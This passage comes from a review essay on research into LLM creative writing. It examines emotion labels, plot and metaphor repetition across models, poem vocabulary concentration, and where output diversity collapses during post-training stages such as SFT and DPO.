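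The generated protagonists were more often stylised, meaning they resembled familiar types, and more often changed during the story. Most of the generated stories also settled what became of the protagonist, while most of the human stories left something open. Brei and colleagues suggest that the change in protagonists may often be emotional, from sadness to joy, which would be a very conventional arc. This is a guess, because they classified characters and did not track emotions.

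The difference was less clear on the one scale, of the eight, that comes closest to measuring mixed feelings. Brei and colleagues called a character complex if they had several traits, desires or motives that could conflict with one another. By this definition, most protagonists were complex in both human and generated stories. The models also wrote open endings fairly often. When the researchers repeated prompts, only 3% of the prompts produced protagonists whose endings were labeled the same way, open or closed, every time. In science fiction and fantasy, 59% of generated protagonists had closed endings.

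Even expert readers agreed only moderately on these classifications, so small differences in the study mean little. The researchers also sampled from the open models at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, which may have produced more conventional characters than sampling from the models' unaltered probabilities would have.

### Asking for 171 different emotions

A model that writes about grief whenever nobody specifies an emotion might still be able to write about a more particular one when asked. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write 1,539 stories, nine for each of 171 emotions. In each story, a character experienced the emotion but the text did not name it. The researchers were following an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mainly wanted to know how models represent emotions internally.

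They ran both sets of stories through both models and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its nine stories and removed components that also appeared in neutral texts. They then looked for the direction along which the 171 averages differed most. In both models, an emotion's position along this direction correlated strongly with how pleasant people rate it. At the layer where the correlation was strongest, it was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the stories. The earlier study reported 0.81 for Claude.

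The requested emotion evidently affected the stories, because a model could estimate from the text how pleasant that emotion was. But this doesn't show that the stories conveyed 171 different feelings. Suppose a model had only two stock stories, a cheerful one for every pleasant emotion and a gloomy one for every unpleasant emotion. If people's ratings were spread evenly from unpleasant to pleasant, this two-way split would correlate with them at 0.87, even though nobody could tell a story about relief from one about gratitude.

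Van der Ben and colleagues compared the second main direction with arousal, or how intense and activating people consider an emotion, which separates rage from gloom and excitement from contentment. With Gemma's stories, the correlation reached 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other, but with Apertus's stories it never rose above 0.21 in either. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories contained clearer signs of intensity, but they did not examine the texts to check. If they are right, Gemma and Apertus differ in how well they can distinguish emotions in their stories, even when told exactly which one to write about.

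A more direct test would have readers of the stories choose between closely related emotions, such as relief, gratitude and contentment. It would need human-written stories for comparison, because readers often disagree about specific emotions in human writing too, as they did with the posts on Vent. It would also need requests for mixed emotions, since all 171 requests were for a single emotion. Even a good result would show only what models can do when asked. A model might be able to write about relief mixed with shame but almost never do so without a request.

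### What emotion labels miss

Counting emotion labels can show whether stories contain more sadness or less anger, but not whether an emotion is nuanced. For example, two stories might each have ten sentences. In one, a man mourns his dog for five sentences, then spends five feeling relieved that a lost parcel has arrived. In the other, a son clears out his dead father's flat, and sadness and relief alternate from one sentence to the next until they are hard to separate. A classifier that gives each sentence one label could label half the sentences sadness and half relief in both stories, even though only the second is about a mixed feeling.

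The classifier that Li and colleagues used scores every label, so a sentence could score highly for two emotions. When they used these scores to check their totals, the gap between human authors and the final assistant on the New Yorker stories shrank only slightly. They did not look for sentences that mixed emotions. Doing so would catch some mixed feelings within a sentence, but detecting a feeling that develops over several pages would still require a reader or a model that considers the whole story.

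The labels also fit the stock emotions poorly. GoEmotions has no label for nostalgia. The test set for the literary classifier contained only four sentences about grief, and the classifier recognised none of them. It found all six sentences about love, but half the sentences it labelled as love were about something else. Li and colleagues therefore relied on broader families of emotions, for which GPT-5.5's labels agreed fairly well with people's. But the sadness family also includes disappointment and remorse, so a model could replace subtle remorse with plain grief without changing the family's total.

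An emotional story can also contain many neutral sentences. A story about a dying parent could consist largely of sentences about hospital corridors and cups of tea. The classifier might label most of them neutral, but the story would still depend on a stock emotion. The 45% of neutral sentences from Olmo's final assistant could therefore reflect either restrained writing or sentimental plots told in calm prose. Distinguishing between them would require labeling what each story is about as well as what each sentence expresses.

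The choice of human stories can change the result as much as the choice of labels. Olmo's final assistant wrote about half as many sentences of conflict, surprise and curiosity as the New Yorker authors, but about three quarters as many as the StoryStar authors. The other studies compared models with students, Reddit users and published book authors. None of them used a representative sample of the fiction in the models' training text, the most relevant comparison for the frequency argument.

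## How alike generated stories and poems are

A model could match human writers on every count of emotions and still tell the same story repeatedly. To show that a model is mode-seeking, a study needs to compare its stories with human writing. If half of a model's stories mention a lighthouse, for example, that shows narrowing only if human writers given the same prompt would mention one less often. Ideally, the study has several human stories and several generated ones for each prompt, but most studies of sameness have plenty of generated text and much less human text.

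### How often a plot turn comes back

In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station loses his way and asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and had it write 100 continuations at temperature 1. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. In the examples printed in the paper, the policeman smiles, tips his cap or walks the man to the station, which removes the unease built up by Kafka's opening.

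Xu and colleagues turned this kind of repetition into a number, which they call the Sui Generis score, after the Latin for "of its own kind". It works as follows:

1. Cut a story into segments of 50 words, or 30 words for a plot summary.
2. Stop the story after each segment in turn and have a model write 20 new continuations from there.
3. For each later segment of the original story, ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a similar piece of plot, ignoring names, particular objects and exact dates. The share of continuations that do is the echo rate.
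4. Take minus the logarithm of each echo rate and average the results, giving more weight to continuations that started earlier in the story.

For segment i, with pᵢⱼ as its echo rate among continuations that started after segment j,

SGᵢ = −Σ 0.9ʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σ 0.9ʲ

where both sums run over every j from 1 to i − 1. Suppose the fourth segment of a story has echoes in 2 of the 20 continuations that started after the first segment, in 5 that started after the second and in 10 that started after the third. Its score is about 1.5. A high score means that the model rarely thinks up that turn of the plot by itself.

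The weights penalise plot turns that the model reaches after seeing little of the story. One generated story begins in 1989 with a 2016 Toyota crashed into a lamp post. Even when the model continued this story from only the first two segments, it often put an unconscious driver in the car. It sent the detective to a physicist's laboratory only when the text it was given had introduced the physicist.

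Xu and colleagues scored 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes for plot uniqueness, then scored stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored significantly higher than both models' stories in both collections. On a subset of 40 prompts, the gap between human and Llama stories was more than 6 points. When GPT-4 instead of Llama wrote the continuations used to score Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit stories. The two models therefore used many of the same plot turns, even though they came from different companies.

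The score seems to measure plot rather than wording. After Llama paraphrased ten human stories, their scores fell by only 4% on average. Four people also rated how surprising they found 159 segments of generated stories, and their average ratings correlated with the scores at 0.55.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. An echo rate of zero has no logarithm, so the program replaces it with a tiny number. A segment with no echoes gets 13.8, which corresponds to a rate of one in a million, while a segment with a single echo at every stopping point gets 3.0. The average therefore depends heavily on how many segments have no echoes in 20 tries. In one trial, GPT-4 wrote a story piece by piece, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates at each step. The story matched human scores when measured with 20 continuations per stopping point, but it scored 6.4 points below the human story with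 100, which can detect rarer echoes.

A more basic limitation is that models wrote all the continuations, so a human story's score measures how rarely a model would have produced its plot, not how rarely another person would have. If every human author on the forum had ended a story with the same joke and no model ever wrote it, all those endings would get the highest score. The study also sampled the continuations with top-p 0.5, which by itself makes them less varied. The study is strong evidence that these models repeat their plots and that human plots are mostly outside the models' usual range, but it does not directly compare how varied human and model stories are.

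### Which of two stories is closer to a third

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, did make that comparison. They collected 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories each had at least 100 upvotes and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt. Four of them were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, the most recent leading assistants in any study of stories discussed here. The other six were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

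The judge reads a reference story and two others from the same prompt, then decides which of the two has a narrative more similar to the reference. People judged 100 such triplets, twice each, and agreed on 86% of them. When the reference was a generated story and the other two were by a human and a different model, they picked the model's story 91% of the time.

For the full set of 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared embeddings of these. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the program chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models and 74% of the time for Kimi. When the reference and one candidate were both written by humans, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a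 model's story than with another human's.

Simple geometry can explain this result, which would be strange if generated stories were merely different from human ones. If the human stories for one prompt are points scattered around a centre, the average squared distance between two of them is twice the average squared distance from a point to the centre. A writer who always produced something near the centre would therefore be closer to most human authors than they are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel reach the same interpretation, describing the leading assistants' stories as a "mean" narrative. But a model that always chose the most popular human plot could give a similar result, so the judgments do not show that models literally average stories.

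When GPT-5 judged the triplets directly and only its most confident judgments were counted, the human share fell to 6.8% with alternatives from the four leading assistants. It was 50.0% with alternatives from the small Olmo models, whose stories were unlike human ones but still like each other. More capable models apparently write stories that are closer to what people write but still less varied than people's.

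The comparison is uneven because two people wrote the human stories for each prompt, while one model wrote both of its stories. A person answering the same prompt twice might well repeat a plot too. But this difference can't explain why stories by different models were also so much closer to each other than to human stories.

### Temperature and requests for something different

Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried to make the stories more varied by having models take turns writing on a prompt. Each model saw every earlier generated story, including those by other models, and was told to write something as different as possible. This reduced how often a model's stories resembled its own earlier ones, but generated stories remained much closer to each other than to human stories. Telling a model to avoid earlier stories evidently does not show it what human writers would have written instead.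 Character names follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that banning the names a model used most mostly made it repeat new ones.

The other test varied temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.85 to 1.0 for the three small Olmo models. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected only the version that had gone through SFT but no preference training. The judge picked that model's own story as the closer one 99% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 77% of the time at 1.0. The preference-trained versions hardly changed. The judge in both tests was a small trained model that agreed with people 77% of the time, less often than the other methods did, so it could have missed small effects. The test also didn't cover temperatures above 1.

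Higher settings do seem to help somewhat in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a study of people and a model writing together. A more random setting made the model's text more varied in every round, but still less varied than purely human text. The paper suggests that the extra variety may reduce coherence somewhat.

### One story at a time

These results help explain why people who read a single generated story often find it original. A reader who sees the policeman recommend the second left has no reason to suspect that half of the other versions contain the same advice. Someone who reads five versions has about an 81% chance of seeing the second left at least twice. The bakery appears in only 16% of versions, so someone who reads ten has about a 50% chance of seeing it at least twice.

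Readers also judge originality by what they have read before, which is mostly human writing. A plot turn that is rare in human fiction but very common in one model's output will look inventive until the reader has seen several stories by that model. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the contradictory findings about whether models are creative. Results can favour the model when people rate stories one at a time, but usually don't when studies compare whole collections.

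The same reasoning applies to feelings. A hopeful last line about honouring a dead daughter's memory may move someone who reads it once, but whether it seems like kitsch could depend on how many hopeful last lines that person has already read. Each user may therefore be satisfied with a story even if stories are highly repetitive across users. A study that gives each reader one story or a handful of pairs cannot measure the effect of having read many similar endings.

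### Answers from different models

Sameness between models matters because a reader cannot escape it by switching assistants. *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), the largest study of this sameness, tested more than 70 models on 100 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for a metaphor, a slogan or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The study then compared embeddings of the answers, with a similarity of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction.

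A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. Both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the match is less surprising, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

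Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request would exceed that baseline, because they share a topic and a format. They took answers from 43 of the original models and compared only pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The shared request therefore doesn't explain all of the repetition, but a similarity of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repetition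 than it first appears.

The best-known example from the original study is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and used another model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the older models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Some of the rare ones came from answers that listed several metaphors, and among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

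Nobody knows how often people would compare time to a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a large group of people might choose it very often too, so a faithful copy of human writing may repeat it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors from paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the results. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

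Rewording the request helped a little. The model was told either to write a metaphor as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance, and more of the answers could not be classified.

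### A million poems

A small sample may miss rare ideas, so it can't show whether a model knows only a few ideas or knows others but seldom uses them. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, therefore generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models write about 70,000 requests so that the results would not depend on one wording.

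Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one small Ministral model used it in 65%. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine". Other words and phrases were common in only one model family. Each Gemma model used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, but no other model used it in more than 2%. One of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

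To measure concentration, Matthews and Hamilton ranked each model's content words by how many poems contained them, then calculated the share of all these appearances that came from the top 1% of words. They did the same for pairs of rhyming words at most two lines apart. The human poems came from the Poetry Foundation's online collection of mostly well-known poetry.

| | Lowest of 16 models | Highest of 16 models | Human poems |
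|---|---|---|---|
| Share covered by top 1% of content words | 46.3% | 61.5% | 24.9% |
| Share covered by top 1% of rhyming pairs | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.9% |

The difference is large, but it probably overstates how much narrower the models are. There were only 1,442 human poems, compared with roughly 70,000 per model. A bigger collection contains more rare words, so the top 1% of its vocabulary is a longer list and will usually cover more of the text. If a poet uses 5,000 different words in a small book and 20,000 in their collected works, the top 1% grows from 50 words to 200. Comparing samples of equal size would remove this effect. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human set is small, that its forms and subjects are not balanced like those of the generated poems, and that published poets are unusually skilled.

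Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs, and the largest ranges were 6,929 words and about 20,000 pairs. The models could rhyme in thousands of ways but kept returning to a few hundred, which is what "lazy" means in the paper's title. This fits the definition of mode-seeking well, since the unusual choices are still in the distribution but have become improbable. Some of the rare words are errors, such as "unrelentless" or fragments left over from formatting, so not all of the range reflects poetic skill.

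### Variety supplied by the request

If a model can still write unusual stories but rarely does, a more specific prompt should bring some of them out. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, found that this works surprisingly well. GPT-5 wrote opening chapters of novels from two types of prompt. The bare prompt asked only for the first chapter of a novel of a certain kind. The detailed prompt asked for originality and a plan, and gave the biography of an invented author modelled on a real one, including birthplace, career and style. The table shows the average similarity between texts of the same kind, with lower numbers meaning more variety.

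| Type of novel | Human novels | GPT-5, author biographies | GPT-5, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted for literary prizes | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.665 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.610 | 0.657 |

GPT-5's chapters were more alike than human novels with the bare prompt, as in the other studies, but less alike in all three genres with the biographies. This is the clearest result against the view that sameness is a fixed property of the models.

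Part of this result may come from how Wilkens measured similarity. Wilkens represented each human novel by an embedding averaged over the whole book, but gave each generated chapter its own embedding. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to a single passage, which could make the novels look more alike than their opening chapters are. The comparison between GPT-5's two sets of chapters does not have this problem, and there the biographies made a large difference for prize fiction.

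The variety also came mainly from the 233 biographies, which were based on prize-nominated authors. Chapters that GPT-5 wrote from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than with the bare prompt. A new biography therefore seems to have changed what the model wrote, but the model wrote much the same thing each time it got the same biography. This suggests that varying the prompt is a practical remedy, although most people who ask for a story don't supply many different starting points.

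### Models that are too varied

Some models are less repetitive than people, at least outside fiction. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured this with collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same request are the same or, for long answers, their expected similarity. They divided the model's collision probability by the human one. The ratio is 1 when the model is as varied as people, above 1 when it is more repetitive and below 1 when it is more varied.

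Four small assistants, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, were tested on opinion surveys and programming problems. A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers were too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means that they were too varied. On the surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the other was close to 1. On the programming problems, both Gemma models were too repetitive, with ratios up to 1.64, and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios down to 0.74. At least one Qwen model was therefore too repetitive on surveys but too varied on programs, so the general claim that language models narrow human variety is too strong.

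Further fine-tuning on human answers corrected both problems. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. But very small amounts of data sometimes made the results worse. The median ratio for the model that had started near 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect the repair. They prove that the gap between the model's and the human collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(human‖model), the divergence that next-token training reduces. A model that has learned the human distribution almost perfectly therefore can't be much more repetitive than people are. But the bound is of little use for whole stories. An average error of 0.01 per token adds up to a divergence of 8 over an 800-token story, which gives a bound of about 2.8. Two probabilities can't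 differ by more than 1, so this rules nothing out. Fine-tuning on many human stories per prompt might still work, but the experiments did not include fiction.

### Counting only the good stories

Variety is also easy to achieve by writing badly. A model that outputs random words never repeats itself, and nobody would call it creative. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose counting variety only among outputs that are good enough to use. For a pair of stories, their measure is

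quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity of A and B)

with all three values between 0 and 1. Suppose one model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, while another's have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6. Without the quality terms, the first model is twice as varied, at 0.8 to 0.4. With them, the second is more than four times as varied, at 0.32 to 0.07.

Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families showed a similar pattern on 100 prompts from the Reddit forum, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both quality and similarity. By similarity alone, the preference-trained models were much less varied than base models and models with only SFT, but they ranked above both once quality counted. Shypula and colleagues ran a parallel test on programs, where running the code shows whether it works and whether two programs do the same thing. Among programs that worked, the preference-trained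 models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Their advantage came from writing many more working programs, which outweighed the repetition.

This is probably the right measure for someone who wants ten usable story ideas. It is less useful for judging whether good generated stories resemble each other, because a large gain in quality can hide a loss of variety. It does give a fair reason to question comparisons with base models, whose variety includes a lot of incoherent text. The comparison with human writers is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the human stories that Thennal D K and Hatzel used had each earned at least 100 upvotes, so readers evidently thought they were good. Those stories were still much less alike than the stories of any leading assistant.

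## At which stage of training the narrowing appears

Nearly all the assistants in those comparisons had finished every stage of training, so their sameness could have come from any stage. Some developers also release the base model, and a few release a checkpoint after each later stage, which lets researchers look for the point where variety drops. For stories, most of the drop comes at SFT, before any preference training. Researchers still dispute whether SFT causes the drop or only brings out habits the model picked up in pretraining.

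### Base models and their post-trained versions

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of these versions came from successive stages of Tülu 3, a public training recipe, and were taken after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own assistant.

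When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. Their answers deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much as the base model's, or more. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so later training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against a program that could read their probabilities. The program always chose the best reply to the model's most likely move, so a predictable model lost. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of rounds.

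| Game and model size | Perfectly random play | Base | Tülu after SFT | Tülu after DPO | Full Tülu | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hiding game, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hiding game, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

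The base model did best in every row, though it still fell well short of random play. In the hiding game, SFT accounts for a little over half of the fall from the base model to the full Tülu model. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT accounts for only a fifth to a third of the fall, and DPO accounts for a larger share. So preference training can matter a great deal, at least for choices this simple.

West and Potts had three of the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems on everyday subjects such as coffee and sleep. People compared the poems in pairs, in four contests of 15 poems each, five per model. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, which would happen by chance about once in 81 times. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the best-liked one only once. Across the contests, people's overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but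 not with originality (−0.08). If the raters behind preference training have similar taste, an assistant would get little reward for originality.

These contests judged the best poem and did not measure how similar a model's poems were to each other. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) measured this similarity in continuations of Reddit posts. In every pair of models, the base model's continuations varied more in wording and meaning than the instruction-tuned model's.

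### Stories after each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 kinds of task, including prompts from the Reddit writing forum. Each model answered each prompt 16 times. The checkpoints belong to three lines that share a base model:

- Think went through SFT on step-by-step reasoning, then DPO and RLVR.
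- Instruct went through the same three stages with different data, and answers directly.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The main measure of variety was the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. Over all 15 tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in Think and 38% in Instruct. DPO then removed a further 4% of the base model's variety in Think and 23% in Instruct. The final stage restored 4% in Think and removed 5% in Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept about 93% on average.

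The two lines were much more alike for stories. The table gives the effective number of different stories among the 16 and how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the checkpoint's story to the base model's.

| Stage | Think, effective number | Think, preferred to base | Instruct, effective number | Instruct, preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – | 6.9 | – |
| SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% | 3.2 | 93.1% |
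| DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| RLVR | 2.6 | 97.3% | 2.6 | 97.3% |

The effective number comes from a table of similarities between every pair of stories. Dividing this table by 16 and taking its eigenvalues λ gives

effective number = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If all 16 stories were identical, one eigenvalue would be 1 and the result would be 1. If they formed two equal groups of identical stories, two eigenvalues would be ½ and the result would be 2.

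Most of the narrowing in stories therefore happened during SFT, as did the largest changes to emotion in the larger Olmo model's continuations. Typicality bias in a reward cannot have acted directly during SFT, because SFT has no reward. But DPO comes after SFT, when there is less variety left to lose. In Instruct's stories, DPO removed 9% of the base model's variety, which was 18% of what remained after SFT.

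The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety in stories (an effective number of 6.7 to 7.0), but their stories were no better than the base model's, and GPT-4.1 mini preferred them only about half the time. Most of their rewards concerned mathematics, programming or following instructions, so training put little pressure on how they wrote fiction. Reinforcement learning can still narrow output where its reward applies, as it did on grade-school math problems, where the RLVR stage of Instruct's training alone removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's. The study did not apply a reward for pleasing stories directly to a base model, which would be a much better test of preference training.

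Some of the base model's variety in stories was probably poor writing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure variety among the correct answers only. When they did, about 83% of the loss in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, where almost all the lost variety had been in wrong answers. This check isn't possible for stories, which have no correct answers. Although the base model's stories varied more in meaning, they scored only 0.23 on variety of word sequences, compared with 0.80 for the finished Think model. Repetitive passages could explain the low score, since all the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and base models are known to repeat themselves at low temperatures. The temperature setting did not create the gap in meaning, because the base model's effective number rose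 to 7.9 at its recommended settings. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which compares research on diversity, lists another study in which instruction tuning increased variety in wording but reduced it in meaning.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. When they stopped the finished Think model from writing out its reasoning, the average distance between its stories rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54.

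### What supervised fine-tuning copies

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their SFT data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after its SFT. The broader data therefore restored some of the variety that Think had lost.

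The list of sources also makes it harder to tell which stage caused the narrowing. GPT-4 had already gone through preference training when it wrote those answers. If that training had narrowed its stories, Olmo would learn to write similarly narrow stories during SFT, before its own preference training began. The table above shows when the narrowing appears in Olmo's training, but the cause could be the training of the models that supplied the answers.

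*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of SFT data more directly by fine-tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 short synthetic stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. This follows from the copying result for next-token prediction when the training text is narrow.

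They found the same connection in ordinary SFT. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied text, and so did models trained on more examples. Springer and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. The connection between close fit and reduced variety may explain this pattern, since a large model has more capacity to learn the SFT data exactly, including its lack of variety.

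### Metaphors from base models

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) give almost the opposite explanation. They argue that models learn the sameness in pretraining, and that SFT only exposes and strengthens it. West also worked with Potts on the earlier comparison of base and post-trained models.

The first test used the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues' large study of sameness between models. After SFT, answers were already similar, with average similarities of 0.79 and 0.81 for two Olmo 3 models and 0.71 and 0.73 for two Tülu models. The Tülu figures are not high, because Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis found that answers to these requests typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. DPO then raised the Tülu models to 0.80 and 0.82, removing about a third of the remaining dissimilarity, so preference training may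 have caused much of the narrowing in these two models.

Their more interesting evidence comes from three base models, which they had complete a sentence that began "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". They did the same for nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The answers were fairly varied, with time described as a rubber band or a worm, for example. Then they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, as an assistant might. The table shows the most common metaphor for each topic with this opening, out of 100 answers at temperature 1. The last row shows the Llama model after a small amount of SFT, described below.

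| Model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | river, 57% | photograph, 79% | shadow, 20% | map, 31% | seed, 30% |

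A base model with no post-training can therefore be extremely repetitive. Time was the extreme case, though, and for most other topics the most common metaphor made up less than half of the answers. The plain completions were also messier, so the program that extracted the metaphors sometimes missed the main image. This may have made the completions look more varied than they were.

Like an assistant's greeting, a prompt containing three well-known metaphors as examples also produced rivers and thieves. With one set of familiar examples, such as a roller coaster and a storm, 82% of the Llama model's metaphors for time were rivers. That fell to 27% with less conventional examples, such as a library and a kettle, and 71% of the answers used neither a river nor a thief. The base model seems to match the style of the prompt, whether or not that style is clichéd.

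### How many examples it takes to install a favourite

For the last row of the table, Fortier and colleagues controlled the SFT data. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on other topics, which taught it the format without suggesting any of the metaphors in the table. The model still produced some metaphors much more often than others, and this tendency must have come from pretraining.

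The researchers next added a single metaphor for each of the five topics to the training data. When they added the model's favourite image for a topic, that image's share reached 48% to 92%, depending on the topic. When they added its sixth most common image, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model never used implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, even after training on each example 14 times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can make a model use a favourite image more often but cannot give it a new favourite.

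Their own further test contradicts the strong form of this conclusion. When they put five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor into the training data, less than 1% of that small dataset, the model learned to use it. A commercial SFT dataset can have millions of examples, and if thousands of its stories feature a woman called Elara, a model could learn to use the name even if it was rare in pretraining.

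A single strange example could also change the output without being copied. In a version of the experiment that updated all of the model's parameters, the cupcake never appeared, but photographs fell from 79% of the metaphors for nostalgia to 32%. The model's preferences from pretraining were therefore less stable than the failure of the food metaphors suggests.

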